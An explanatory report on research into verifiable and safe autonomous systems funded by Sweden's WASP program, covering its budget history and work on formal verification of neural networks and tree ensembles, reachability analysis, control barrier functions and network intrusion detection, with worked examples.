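# Research on trustworthy, verifiable and safe autonomous systems in Sweden's WASP program

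## What is WASP, and how much of its research concerns safety?

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is Sweden's largest research program. It funds basic research, doctoral education and the recruitment of professors in artificial intelligence, software and autonomous systems. Autonomous systems are machines or programs, such as self-driving trucks, warehouse robots and rescue drones, that sense their surroundings and act on them without a person directing each step. Most of the money comes from the private Swedish Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, and the rest from universities and companies.

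The foundation announced the program in May 2015, with Linköping University as host and a budget of SEK 1.8 billion. In its 2025 tenth-anniversary impact report, WASP says the motive was a fear of falling behind, because computing power was making self-learning machines possible and other countries were investing, while Sweden lacked the expertise. The first plan was smaller than what followed, covering only autonomous systems and aiming for 200 doctoral students and 16 recruited faculty. The program soon added software to its name, then AI after the foundation gave an extra grant for it in 2017.

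WASP now has six partner universities: Chalmers, KTH, Linköping, Lund, Umeå and Uppsala. Örebro University and Luleå University of Technology have affiliated research groups, and about 80 companies and other organizations take part. By April 2025 WASP had admitted more than 740 doctoral students, of whom more than 180 had graduated. It had hoped to recruit 80 researchers to Sweden by the end of 2031, and by its own count had recruited 83 by May 2026. WASP researchers published 2,242 papers, theses and book chapters from 2016 through 2023, a quarter of them with co-authors from industry.

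### The budget

Web pages give different totals for WASP's budget. Each total was correct when published, but the foundation kept adding money and extending the program, and the older pages stayed online.

| When | Total, SEK | Foundation's share, SEK | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.8 billion | – | 2025 |
| 2019 | 5.5 billion | 4.2 billion | 2029 |
| By 2022 | 6.2 billion | 4.9 billion | 2031 |
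| 2025 | 6.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 2031 |
| 2026 | 7.2 billion | 6.2 billion | at least 2034 |

WASP announced the 2019 figures along with a new grant of nearly SEK 1.3 billion. The 6.2 billion total dates from a later donation of SEK 725 million, which WASP said included 180 million for cybersecurity. That total still appears on Linköping University's *WASP* page. The 6.5 billion in the impact report, which also appears on the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP* page, covers the same period and kinds of money. It is higher mainly because the foundation had since raised its own share by about SEK 200 million. One addition, announced by WASP (2024), was SEK 70 million for spreading AI methods to other sciences.

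Both totals are now out of date. The current total is 7.2 billion. The foundation alone gives 6.2 billion of this, a figure that used to be the total from all sources. Universities and industry supply the remaining 1.0 billion or so, down from about 1.4 billion a year earlier, so all the recent growth comes from the foundation.

### How the money reaches safety research

WASP's four strategic research areas are machine learning, the mathematics of AI, autonomous systems, and software. Safety is not a separate area, and researchers who want to work on it apply for the same grants as everyone else.

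Most WASP research happens in doctoral projects, and some of these are explicitly about safety. Olov Andersson graduated from Linköping in 2020 with the thesis *Learning to make safe real-time decisions under uncertainty for autonomous robots*. Lars Svensson, who began at KTH in 2016 with the first group of WASP students, developed algorithms that plan the movements of self-driving cars and trucks in critical situations. WASP later named both alumnus of the year.

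Andersson and Svensson worked at universities, but WASP also has industrial doctoral students, who are employed by a company and divide the week between it and a university. WASP wants at least 150 of its 600 planned doctorates to be earned this way. The firms with the most such students include Ericsson, Saab, Scania and Zenseact, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving software. Zenseact's technology chief, Erik Coelingh, credits these students with methods that the company is now building into the simulations it uses to test its software, and says the methods make testing safer and more realistic. This is a partner's endorsement in an anniversary publication and isn't supported by measurements, but it does show one way doctoral research can end up being used in car development.

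Recruited faculty get a larger package, which as standard covers the researcher's salary for four years, one or two doctoral positions for four years each, and two postdoctoral positions for two years each. The recruits largely choose their own problems, so whether a package funds safety research depends on whom the universities hire. WASP also supports postdocs who work in industry. By 2025, WASP and the foundation had given 28 WASP graduates scholarships for postdoctoral work abroad.

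WASP does not fund all the research its people publish. Some doctoral students are only affiliated, which means they take WASP courses and join the trips while another funder pays for their research. Professors recruited by WASP also win outside grants. WASP counts 94 significant ones awarded to its recruits, faculty and managers between 2016 and 2024, from funders such as the European Research Council. The program may therefore have contributed a great deal or nothing to a paper by a "WASP researcher", and readers can tell which only from the paper's funding statement.

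The largest single grants are the NESTs (Novelty, Excellence, Synergy and Team), each of which funds a group of researchers from different disciplines to work together on one hard problem for five years. In the first call, which opened in December 2020, WASP capped funding at SEK 4 million a year per team, or SEK 20 million in total, and planned to fund at most six teams. More than 100 researchers took part in 35 applications. According to WASP's *NEST Environments* page, nine won grants after international peer review. Linköping University (2022) reported that each would receive the full SEK 20 million.

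The nine projects covered a wide range of topics. WASP's examples were projects on computing systems for data-heavy work, the security of internet-connected devices, and robots for space and the deep sea, which is the field of the NEST called DISCOWER. A second call in 2023, limited to cybersecurity, led to five awards of up to SEK 20 million each. WASP presented them as part of a SEK 200 million effort in cybersecurity research and recruitment.

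Other NESTs have little to do with the safety of AI itself. WASP runs joint calls with two sister programs, in life science and materials science. In November 2026 WASP (2026) announced four new projects with the materials program, chosen from 43 applications and worth a total of SEK 95.3 million. One team will look for ways to destroy PFAS pollutants, and another will build sensors that detect hydrogen leaks. These projects may well protect people, but they use AI as a tool and do not study whether the AI is safe.

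### Safety in WASP's stated aims

WASP's vision and mission statements are about excellent research, competence, and benefit to Swedish society and industry, and do not mention safety. The word appears in the program's descriptions of its research areas.

In its 2025 impact report, WASP says that work on foundational questions in machine learning has put "substantial focus" on the efficiency and safety of algorithms. The mathematicians describe rigorous understanding as the way to make key algorithms reliable and trustworthy. The clearest statement comes from the software area, where the first of five main topics is testing, validation and verification. WASP sums up this topic as the question of how AI and autonomous systems can be "cleared" for quality, safety and reliability, which suggests that someone must have a reason to approve a system before it is used.

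Anders Ynnerman, who chairs WASP's board, and Amy Loutfi, the program director, similarly told the foundation that the research is "a lot about ensuring that systems work as intended". This is broader than safety, since it also covers making a translation program useful, but it is close to what many engineers mean by "safety".

WASP (2026) suggested ten topics for its newest open call, NEST Futures. Two of them name safety or trustworthiness: "Resilient, Safe AI Systems" and "Trustworthy and Secure AI-Augmented Software". Applicants could also propose other topics. Reviewers judge scientific quality, novelty, the merits of the team, the mix of disciplines, and relevance to Swedish society and industry, but they give no extra credit for a focus on safety.

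WASP has now awarded all SEK 140 million it had for the call, which was enough for seven teams at SEK 20 million each. Techkoll's *WASP satsar 140 miljoner kronor på sju forskningsprojekt* (2026), an AI-written news item that cites WASP's announcement of 2 December, reports seven awards, with projects to start in January 2027 or later. Techkoll does not name the projects, and a topic's inclusion in the call is not evidence that a team working on it won, so it is unclear how many of the seven concern safety.

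WASP does not report how much of its total funding goes to safety, either in its impact report or in its overview of the program's funding. The closest thing to a safety budget is the cybersecurity funding, but it is a poor substitute. Some security research protects autonomous machines from attack, but much of the field is about data and networks, and the cybersecurity funding would not include work on keeping a robot from hitting someone by accident. Counting projects would not help much either. Andersson's thesis, for example, covers safe decisions, machine learning and robotics, and any rule for splitting its cost among the three would be arbitrary. The documents support only the weaker claim that safety is a recurring theme across WASP's areas but that the program has never made it a goal with its own funding.

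### What it takes to guarantee that a machine is safe

WASP runs several research arenas where academics and companies test ideas on real equipment. One of them, WARA Public Safety, is about rescue work and emergencies rather than AI safety. Linköping University describes a demonstration there in which a drone moved out of the way when a person walked toward it. Spectators could not tell from this whether it would also give way to a cyclist, or to two people coming from opposite sides.

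To cover every case, an engineer needs a guarantee, which consists of a model of the system, a specification and a proof. The model describes how the system and its surroundings can behave. The specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. The proof shows that no behavior the model allows can violate the specification. Producing such a proof is called formal verification.

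An automatic sliding door shows how this works. The specification could be that the door never touches anyone while it is moving. The model might assume that the edge of the door moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second and that people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. In this model, a sensor checks ten times a second and detects anyone within 0.8 metres of the edge. The door starts to close only when the sensor detects nobody, and it stops within 0.2 seconds of a stop signal.

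In the worst case, someone steps inside the 0.8 metres just after a check. Up to 0.1 seconds pass before the next check, and the door takes another 0.2 seconds to stop. During those 0.3 seconds, the person and the door approach each other at no more than 2 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by at most 0.6 metres. At least 0.2 metres remain when the door stops, so the specification holds. This argument covers every walker, path and moment that the model allows, whereas a test with a thousand people would show only how the door behaved for them.

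The guarantee covers only what the model allows. If a child runs at the door at 3 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 3.5 times 0.3, or 1.05 metres, but the sensor gives only 0.8 metres of warning. The door may hit the child even though the proof is correct, because the model did not include a running child. A worn brake that needs half a second to stop the door would also violate the model's assumptions. The guarantee holds only while those assumptions do, so somebody has to check them against the world by means other than the proof.

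The specification can also be inadequate. A door that never moves satisfies this one, and so does a door that stays shut during a fire. An engineer would have to add a requirement that the door opens whenever someone wants to get out, and then prove that the door meets both requirements together.

If dust on the lens cuts the sensor's range from 0.8 to 0.7 metres, the door still stops 0.1 metres short of a walking adult. It therefore has some robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or surroundings change. At a range of 0.6 metres, no margin remains. Safety and cybersecurity overlap when the change is deliberate, as when someone wears a fabric that the sensor cannot detect.

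The door also illustrates a closed loop, in which a controller and the machine it steers are connected so that each action changes the next input. When the door stops, the person walks on, the sensor's view clears and the door starts to close again. An engineer who tested the controller only on recorded sensor readings would miss this, because the recording doesn't respond to what the controller does. Small mistakes can also grow in a closed loop. If a car steers slightly wrong, its next steering command is based on a view of the road from a slightly wrong angle.

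All of this was easy because the door is simple. If its sensor is replaced with a camera and a neural network trained on examples to recognize people, the line "Sees anyone within 0.8 metres" in the model becomes very hard to defend. An engineer could check the old sensor's range with a tape measure, but the line is now a claim about how a program with perhaps millions of learned numbers responds to every possible image of a person, and someone must either prove it or take it on trust.

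## Can a trained model be proved to behave correctly?

The learned numbers in a neural network normally stop changing when training ends. The network is then a fixed function that gives the same image the same label every time. It computes each label by ordinary arithmetic, so in principle one can prove things about its behavior.

The trouble starts with the specification. "Gives the label 'person' to every image of a person" won't do, because nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a person. Researchers mostly settle for a narrower property, local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x if

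f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and ε is a small margin that the engineer chooses. The inputs within this margin form the "ε-ball" around x, which is actually a box. Local robustness requires every input in the ball to get the same label as x, and the engineer can state this requirement without a formula for what a person looks like. The label doesn't have to be right, so a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post is still locally robust at that image if it gives the same wrong label to every input in the ball.

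A test can disprove local robustness by finding a single x′ with a different label, but testing can't realistically prove it because there are too many inputs to try. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) counted 2⁷⁸⁴ (a 237-digit number) noisy versions of one small grey image of a handwritten digit. They also found a digit that a model misread after one pixel changed by an amount too faint to see. A million random samples could easily miss a case like that. In their view, random sampling may not be acceptable in a safety argument unless someone can show mathematically how the samples relate to the property.

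### Intervals, triangles and exact search

A typical network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results to get a number z. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common kind, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This bend at zero makes proofs hard, because without it the whole network would reduce to one linear formula.

Suppose two identical ReLU units receive the same value z, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 3 for inputs in the ball. Their outputs are always equal, so it should be easy to prove that they never differ by more than 0.5.

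The least computationally demanding method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If z lies between −1 and 3, each output lies between 0 and 3, so the difference could be as large as 3 and the proof fails. The arithmetic is correct, but the intervals don't record that both units receive the same z, so the calculation has to allow for one unit being at 3 while the other is at 0.

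Linear relaxation keeps part of that link. It replaces the bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it, so that each output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ 3(z + 1)/4. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where y can be anything from 0 to 0.75. The two outputs could therefore differ by up to 0.75, a much tighter bound than 3 but still too loose for a proof.

Exact search adds a yes/no variable s to each unit, equal to 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The constraints become y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3s and y ≤ z + 1 − s. They force y to be 0 when s = 0 and to equal z when s = 1. If s could also take values between 0 and 1, the same constraints would define the triangle again. Both units output 0 when z is negative and z when it is positive, so their difference is always 0 and the proof succeeds.

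Only units whose z can change sign within the ball need a yes/no variable, but 30 such units already give more than a billion combinations. Good solvers rule out many of these early. In the example, the two combinations in which the variables differ are impossible because both units receive the same z. Still, the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

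*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) calls relaxations "sound but incomplete", meaning that they never certify a false property but may fail to certify a true one, as happened with the triangle. An exact method always reaches an answer if it has enough time, but it may run out of time first. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) write that existing verifiers either take too long or lose too much precision on large sets of inputs. Their tool saves time by analyzing similar ε-balls together.

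### Checking trees instead of networks

John Törnblom, of the aerospace company Saab, and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, a computer science professor at Linköping, chose to verify tree ensembles, which are easier to check than neural networks. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about single inputs, such as whether the other vehicle's speed is above 0.4, and each path ends in a fixed output. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Each path corresponds to a box of inputs, so a verifier has a finite number of boxes to check.

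With 25 trees of depth 20, there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of paths. But if one path requires x ≤ 0 and another requires x > 5, no input can follow both, so a verifier can drop the pair. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used this idea to build VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), with partial funding from WASP.

In their 2019 paper, they trained random forests and gradient boosting models to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. A random forest averages decision trees trained separately, while in gradient boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The models were trained on 30,000 simulated encounters, using six inputs such as relative position and speed. They then checked the ball of radius ε = 0.05 around each of 3,000 test cases.

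| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Test cases with no error in the ball | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 20 | 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s |
| Gradient boosting | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |

VoTE worked, but the models it checked did badly. The most accurate one got 96% of the test cases right, but only about a third of the cases were robust, meaning that the model made no errors in the surrounding ball. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this. Training on 750,000 extra examples with added noise raised the robust share by up to 10.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. It also made the models harder to verify, and the time for the largest forest rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours.

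Images were even harder. Each handwritten digit has 784 inputs, and the 2019 version of VoTE could handle noise only within a 5 × 5 pixel window at a time. The researchers tried to list every box for a model with just five trees and gave up after 72 hours.

A later version, described in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021), starts with rough bounds for the whole ball and splits it into smaller boxes only where the answer is unclear. It could allow noise in all the pixels at once. Checking the full test set took 83 seconds for an ensemble of 100 boosted trees. With 150 trees it took nearly two hours, and 68 images were still undecided after the limit of 60 seconds per image.

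The 2021 paper, also partly funded by WASP, went beyond ε-balls. It studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that neural networks of less than 3 megabytes could replace it. The 2017 paper also introduced an exact verifier for such networks and supplied ten requirements for the system. One requires that, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the system either repeat that advice or report no conflict.

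Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles of 200 trees to imitate the networks. The networks were known to break some of the requirements, so the researchers replaced every training example that broke one. Even with no violations left in the training data, 7 of the 175 checks failed. The verifier took about a second per model for most requirements, but the slowest check took ten minutes. The researchers caution that the ten requirements are "mere sanity checks" and don't make a complete safety argument.

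### Making networks easier to verify

Many systems that use cameras need neural networks, so a better tool for trees doesn't help them much. Ahmed Rezine at Linköping and Amir Aminifar at Lund have worked on verifying neural networks in a joint WASP project. Rezine calls the project SafeML in *VeriDRL*, and it is apparently the one WASP advertised as "Machine Learning with Safety Guarantees".

One approach is to build a better verifier. *SafeDeep* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, including Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) uses linear-programming software to analyze relaxations of a network. Rezine lists it among the methods that are scalable but incomplete.

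The other approach is to change the network. Because relaxations are often inconclusive, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, adjust a network after training to make it easier to verify while trying to preserve the quality of its predictions. WASP partly funded the work.

The two ReLU units show why this can work. If z ranged from −0.2 to 3 instead of from −1 to 3, the triangle would be only about 0.19 tall at z = 0, and the relaxation would prove "at most 0.5" without splitting. A network whose units mostly stay on one side of zero is therefore much easier to verify than another network of the same size. However, the certificate applies only to the adjusted network, so the engineer has to deploy that one.

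The central question of a WASP project at KTH is how to construct what WASP calls "strong polyhedral representations and relaxations" of networks. The project also aims to train networks with guaranteed properties. A polyhedron is a shape with flat faces, like the triangle but often in many dimensions. The triangle gave 0.75 because it treated the two units separately. A polyhedron that covers both units together can include the constraint that their outputs are equal, which proves a difference of 0 without case search. For a whole network, though, the tightest polyhedron may need too many constraints to be practical.

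WASP's project description lists no researchers or papers, so it is hard to credit particular results to the project. The closest match at KTH is the work of Jan Kronqvist, an optimization researcher. In the lecture *MIP and OR for AI*, Kronqvist (2024) presented formulations between the compact but loose kind and the tight but very large kind, along with work on robust training. Elsewhere, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) combines case search with extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation.

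These methods have improved, but size is still a problem. Rezine writes on an undated project page that the state of the art can handle only "very small" networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extended their verification tool to video and to changes in a network's own weights, and added a probabilistic mode for problems where a full proof would take too long. This mode can produce an answer for larger problems, but the answer is not guaranteed to hold for every input.

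### How much does a small ball cover?

The main objection to proofs of local robustness is that they cover only a small ball around each test point, while a vehicle meets a much wider range of situations. In the vehicle study, each ball was 0.1 wide in each of six inputs, whose full ranges were 1 or 2. Even if VoTE had certified all 3,000 balls and none of them overlapped, they would have covered less than 0.1% of the possible inputs. Real encounters don't fill that space evenly, so this figure somewhat exaggerates the gap. But the gap may well be larger for a camera, since dusk or rain changes most of the pixels by far more than a typical ε.

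Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani conceded much of this in 2019, writing that robustness to noise is generally not enough to ensure safety and that choosing the test points "may be problematic". An engineer also cannot require robustness everywhere, because any model that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs right next to it always violate the robustness property.

The answer in their aircraft study is better because the requirement about vertical separation covers every encounter where that separation is large, including those that nobody thought to put in a test set. An engineer can write this requirement as a range of numbers because the model's inputs are physical quantities such as speed and distance. A requirement about pedestrians crossing can't be written this way for a model that takes images as input, since no range of pixel values means "a pedestrian is crossing".

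Rezine considers local robustness a "simple" property and has moved on to models that control machines, such as drones and insulin pumps. A proof about these models has to cover a closed loop, and therefore a whole sequence of actions. This requires methods that scale better by orders of magnitude and a model of the surroundings, which is often random or unknown. One approach is reachability analysis, which computes every state a machine could get into.

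### AIR2 and attacks that no certificate covers

A robustness certificate protects against an attacker who makes small changes to a legitimate input. An intruder in a mobile network has many other options, such as flooding a server or exploiting a bug, and these are hard to describe as small changes to an input. AIR2 (AI for Attack Identification, Response, and Recovery), one of WASP's cybersecurity NESTs, tries to detect such attacks and respond before they do damage.

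Nadjm-Tehrani leads the project, as Linköping University (2024) reported at its launch. The other main participants are Monowar Bhuyan at Umeå, Jendrik Seipp at Linköping and Rolf Stadler at KTH. They want to combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, partly because current deep learning systems can't explain why they recognize something as an attack. WASP's *NEST-project* page lists work on learning defensive strategies through simulated games, on network models that people can interpret, and on telling a denial-of-service attack from a harmless surge in traffic.

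Another question on the page is whether detecting 90% of attacks is good enough. False alarms matter just as much. If one connection in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, operators get about 100 false alarms for every attack.

Operators who have to sort through those alarms need to know what triggered each one, and the work on trees has helped with this. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares two ways of explaining alerts from a tree ensemble. SHAP, the standard method, estimates how much each input contributed to the alert. VoTE-XAI finds a minimal set of input values that guarantees the alert, whatever the other inputs are. This is a little like local robustness with a few inputs fixed and the rest free to vary. On three datasets, with up to 478 inputs, VoTE-XAI's explanations were shorter and more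 consistent across attacks of the same type. The two methods often selected different inputs, but VoTE-XAI missed none of the inputs SHAP ranked highest.

The same two researchers have since built *XION* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026), a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It first learns from harmless traffic which measurements depend on each other, then trains a simple model to predict each measurement from the related ones. During operation, it divides each prediction error by the typical error on harmless traffic. For example, if a connection should carry about 1,000 bytes given its other measurements but carries 1,500, and the typical error is 50, the score is 10. Its alerts list which relationships stopped holding and when.

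XION caught at least as large a share of attacks as Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, in every scenario tested, and ran up to seven times faster. But the tests assumed that attackers had not tampered with the training data and were not adapting to the detector. Leaving out tampering is a significant gap, because Linköping University had named it as a threat when the project began. A robustness certificate, by contrast, holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, but only for inputs inside the ball.

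Detection and explanation are probably the easier half of AIR2's plan. The researchers also want the system to respond on its own and to prove beforehand that its response won't harm the network, since a bad countermeasure could cut off legitimate users. WASP's page leaves open whether fully autonomous management will be viable under new European laws on AI and cybersecurity. "We can't claim that a system is 100 per cent secure," Elisa Bertino, a guest professor who works on AIR2, said in WASP's *The researchers who need to be one step ahead* in 2025.

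## How is a machine kept safe while it moves, learns and meets people?

A certificate of local robustness covers a single prediction, but in a closed loop errors affect later inputs. Whether they grow depends on how the controller responds to them. Suppose a drone should follow a straight line and its controller adds an error of 1 cm at every step. If the controller also corrects half of the existing deviation each time, the drone never strays more than 2 cm. If the existing deviation instead grows by 10% at each step, the drone is 16 cm off after ten steps and more than 11 metres off after fifty. Checking only single actions would not reveal this difference, because the new error at each step is the same in both cases.

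Drifting also takes the drone into situations that nobody checked. If engineers certified its network only in small regions around the inputs of a normal flight, a few errors in a row can push the inputs outside all of those regions. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) points out that much of the early work on verification still studied networks in isolation, for example as image classifiers.

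### Computing every state a machine can reach

Reachability analysis follows a set of states together. A state is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. The engineer first chooses a box of possible starting states, with a range for each number. Software then bounds the actions that the controller could output anywhere in the box, using the same relaxations and yes/no variables as for a single prediction. It combines these bounds with a model of how the machine moves to compute a new box that contains every possible next state, then repeats the process from that box. If no box overlaps the unsafe region, the machine is safe for all the computed steps from every state in the first box.

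The true set of next states is rarely a box, so the software has to draw one around it and treat the extra corners as possible states from then on. As with the triangle relaxation, this over-approximation can cause false alarms but can't make the software miss a real collision. Here, though, it tends to grow with time.

A pendulum making small swings without friction shows why. If its position is plotted against its velocity, suitably scaled, the state moves in a circle. If each step lasts an eighth of a full swing, a square of possible states turns by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long. The next step turns that box too, and the box around it has sides twice as long as the original square's. After eight steps, a full swing, the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call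 this growth the wrapping effect.

One remedy is to compute several steps at once. Two 45-degree turns make a 90-degree turn, which produces an upright square with no extra corners. However, the calculation then needs a copy of the controller and the motion model for every step, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of copies.

Chelsea Sidrane at KTH works on this trade-off and leads VerDa, a project on learned planning and control for robots underwater and in space. The project focuses on neural feedback loops, which are closed loops with a neural network as the controller. According to NAISS's *VerDa* page, it needs supercomputers because computing reachable sets means solving very large optimization problems.

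With Jana Tumova, a roboticist at KTH, Sidrane has automated the choice of how many steps to combine. The algorithm that Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, describe first computes one step, then two at once, then three, until it estimates that a longer calculation would break the time limit. It covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly the length it has reached. They tried it on a simulated pendulum, a cart with a rotating weight, and a car, with networks of 50 to 200 ReLU units. The results for the car with 100 units were:

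| Method | Size of the computed boxes (1 = no excess) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10 s |
| Steps combined by hand | 4.9 | 400 s |
| Steps combined by the algorithm | 3.9 | 117 s |

Each size is the total volume of the computed boxes relative to that of boxes drawn around a million simulated samples. Across the test problems, the algorithm took 20 to 70% less time than the hand-tuned method to reach a similar error. But its boxes for the car were still almost four times too large, and the 100-unit network is tiny compared with one that processes camera images.

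A robot has to do its job as well as stay safe, so engineers also want to prove that it reaches its goal. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) works backward from the goal and computes a set of starting states that is smaller than the true one, so that the robot is certain to reach the goal from every state in it. Boxes that are too large may include states from which the robot misses. The algorithm uses an idea from local robustness. It picks a state from which the robot reaches the goal and finds the nearest state from which it might miss. The robot must reach the goal from every state closer than that, and these states form a ball. The algorithm repeats this to fill in more of the set.

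In the example from the preprint *BURNS* (2025), a network of 30 units steers a simulated robot across a plane for seven one-second steps. With five balls per step, the computation took about 3 minutes and covered roughly 59% of the states that lead to the goal. With 25, it took 13 minutes and covered 94%. The seventh step alone took more than half the time, so the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise reports that no scalable algorithm can compute backward reachable sets directly. Neither of the preprints by Sidrane and Tumova lists a funder, so it is unclear whether WASP paid for this work.

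### Overriding unsafe actions

A control barrier function gets around the size problem, because the engineer doesn't have to analyze the network at all. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The controller may take an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In other words, h may fall no faster than α·h. While h is large it can fall quickly, but it has to slow down as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall any further. A machine that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition therefore stays there.

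Suppose a robot must stop 0.5 metres from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, the engineer can use h = d − 0.5. When the robot drives straight at the wall, h falls at the robot's speed. With α = 1 per second, the speed can be at most d − 0.5, which is 1.5 m/s at a distance of 2 metres and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 metres. The robot slows down smoothly and never gets closer than 0.5 metres to the wall.

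A safety filter takes the action proposed by another controller, such as a neural network, and replaces it with the closest action that satisfies this condition. At 2 metres from the wall, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 1.2 m/s unchanged but reduces 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. If the robot is driving diagonally, the filter limits only the part of the velocity that points toward the wall. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds even for a very large network or one that is still learning.

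The guarantee depends on what the machine can physically do. With α = 2, the condition allows the robot to drive at 3 m/s when it is 2 metres from the wall. If its brakes can slow it by only 2 m/s every second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop and hits the wall. By definition, a control barrier function must always leave the machine some available action that satisfies the condition, so this h does not qualify for this robot. The engineer would need a different h that includes the robot's speed.

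The proof's safety guarantee also depends on the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.6 metres, the filter computes h from d + 0.6 and steers the robot toward a point where the sensor would show 0.5 metres. That point is 0.1 metres beyond the wall, so the robot hits the wall at up to 0.1 m/s, although the proof is valid. With an error of 2 metres, it could hit the wall at 1.5 m/s.

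Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the filter to noisy sensors in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, which WASP partly funded. Their method uses particles, which are weighted guesses about where obstacles might be. The total weight in an area is the expected number of obstacles there. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk τ, and the filter keeps the weight in the danger zone around the robot below ln(1/(1 − τ)). For a risk of 5%, the limit is about 0.051. If 1,000 equally weighted particles represent two obstacles, each particle weighs 0.002, so at most 25 of them may be in the danger zone.

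The researchers tested this on an underwater robot with a sonar. In a tank, a human operator steered the robot while ignoring the obstacles, and the filter changed the commands to keep it away from wooden laths and a second, moving vehicle. The filter took less than 5 milliseconds on average to compute each action. But the 5% is reliable only if the particle cloud is accurate. A sonar that always measured distances as 0.6 metres too long would shift the whole cloud, and the robot could hit something in the same way that it hit the wall.

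### Turning a requirement into a path

Some tasks also have deadlines, which engineers can express in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Roque, Phodapol and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Source and Modular Space Systems with ATMOS*, gave a robot a requirement of this form:

◇(in B) ∧ ◇(in D) ∧ □(not in the obstacle), all within 60 seconds.

The symbol ◇ means "at some time", □ means "always" and ∧ means "and". The robot must visit regions B and D within a minute, in either order, and must never enter the obstacle.

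A planner can't optimize a sentence directly, so it converts each part of the requirement into a margin in metres. For "always avoid the obstacle", the margin is the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle. For "visit B at some time", it is the farthest the robot gets inside B. The margin for the whole requirement is the smallest of these, and the robot meets the requirement if that margin is positive.

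The planner then searches for the path with the largest margin that respects the speed limits and the chosen start and finish. To stay outside a rectangular obstacle, the robot must be left of it, right of it, above it or below it. Yes/no variables encode this choice, much as they encode the two sides of a ReLU. In the experiment the best margin was 0.25 metres, because B and D were too small to allow more. The robot could therefore be up to 0.25 metres from its planned position at any moment and still meet the requirement.

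### DISCOWER: from simulation to hardware

This robot belongs to DISCOWER, the WASP NEST for robots in space and underwater. Its four leaders, all at KTH, are Tumova, control researcher Dimos Dimarogonas, marine engineer Ivan Stenius, and Christer Fuglesang, a professor of space travel and the first Swedish astronaut. They study the two environments together because a robot floating in water behaves somewhat like one in orbit.

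Their laboratory has three "free-flyers", robots about 40 cm wide that float on a thin cushion of air above a smooth epoxy floor. They move by releasing compressed air, much as a spacecraft fires its thrusters. When WASP reported on the new laboratory in April 2024, the researchers were still steering the robots by remote control and hoped to make all three move together autonomously.

Roque and colleagues compared the free-flyers with a simulation of them. The controller used a physical model to plan a short way ahead and replanned continually. In simulation, the robot reached every target with no lasting error. On the real floor, it settled about 10 cm and 5 degrees off at some of the targets. One cause was the floor, which slopes by up to 2 mm per metre, enough to pull the 16.8 kg robot sideways with a force of about 0.3 newtons, roughly a tenth of its maximum thrust. The model also left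 out the thrust lost when several thrusters fire at once. The lasting error disappeared when the researchers added a program that estimates such disturbances and compensates for them.

The temporal-logic plans also worked on hardware, for one robot and for two robots that had to visit several regions in order. The robots lagged behind their planned paths, partly because the planner could not set a hard limit on acceleration, but the lag stayed within the 0.25-metre margin.

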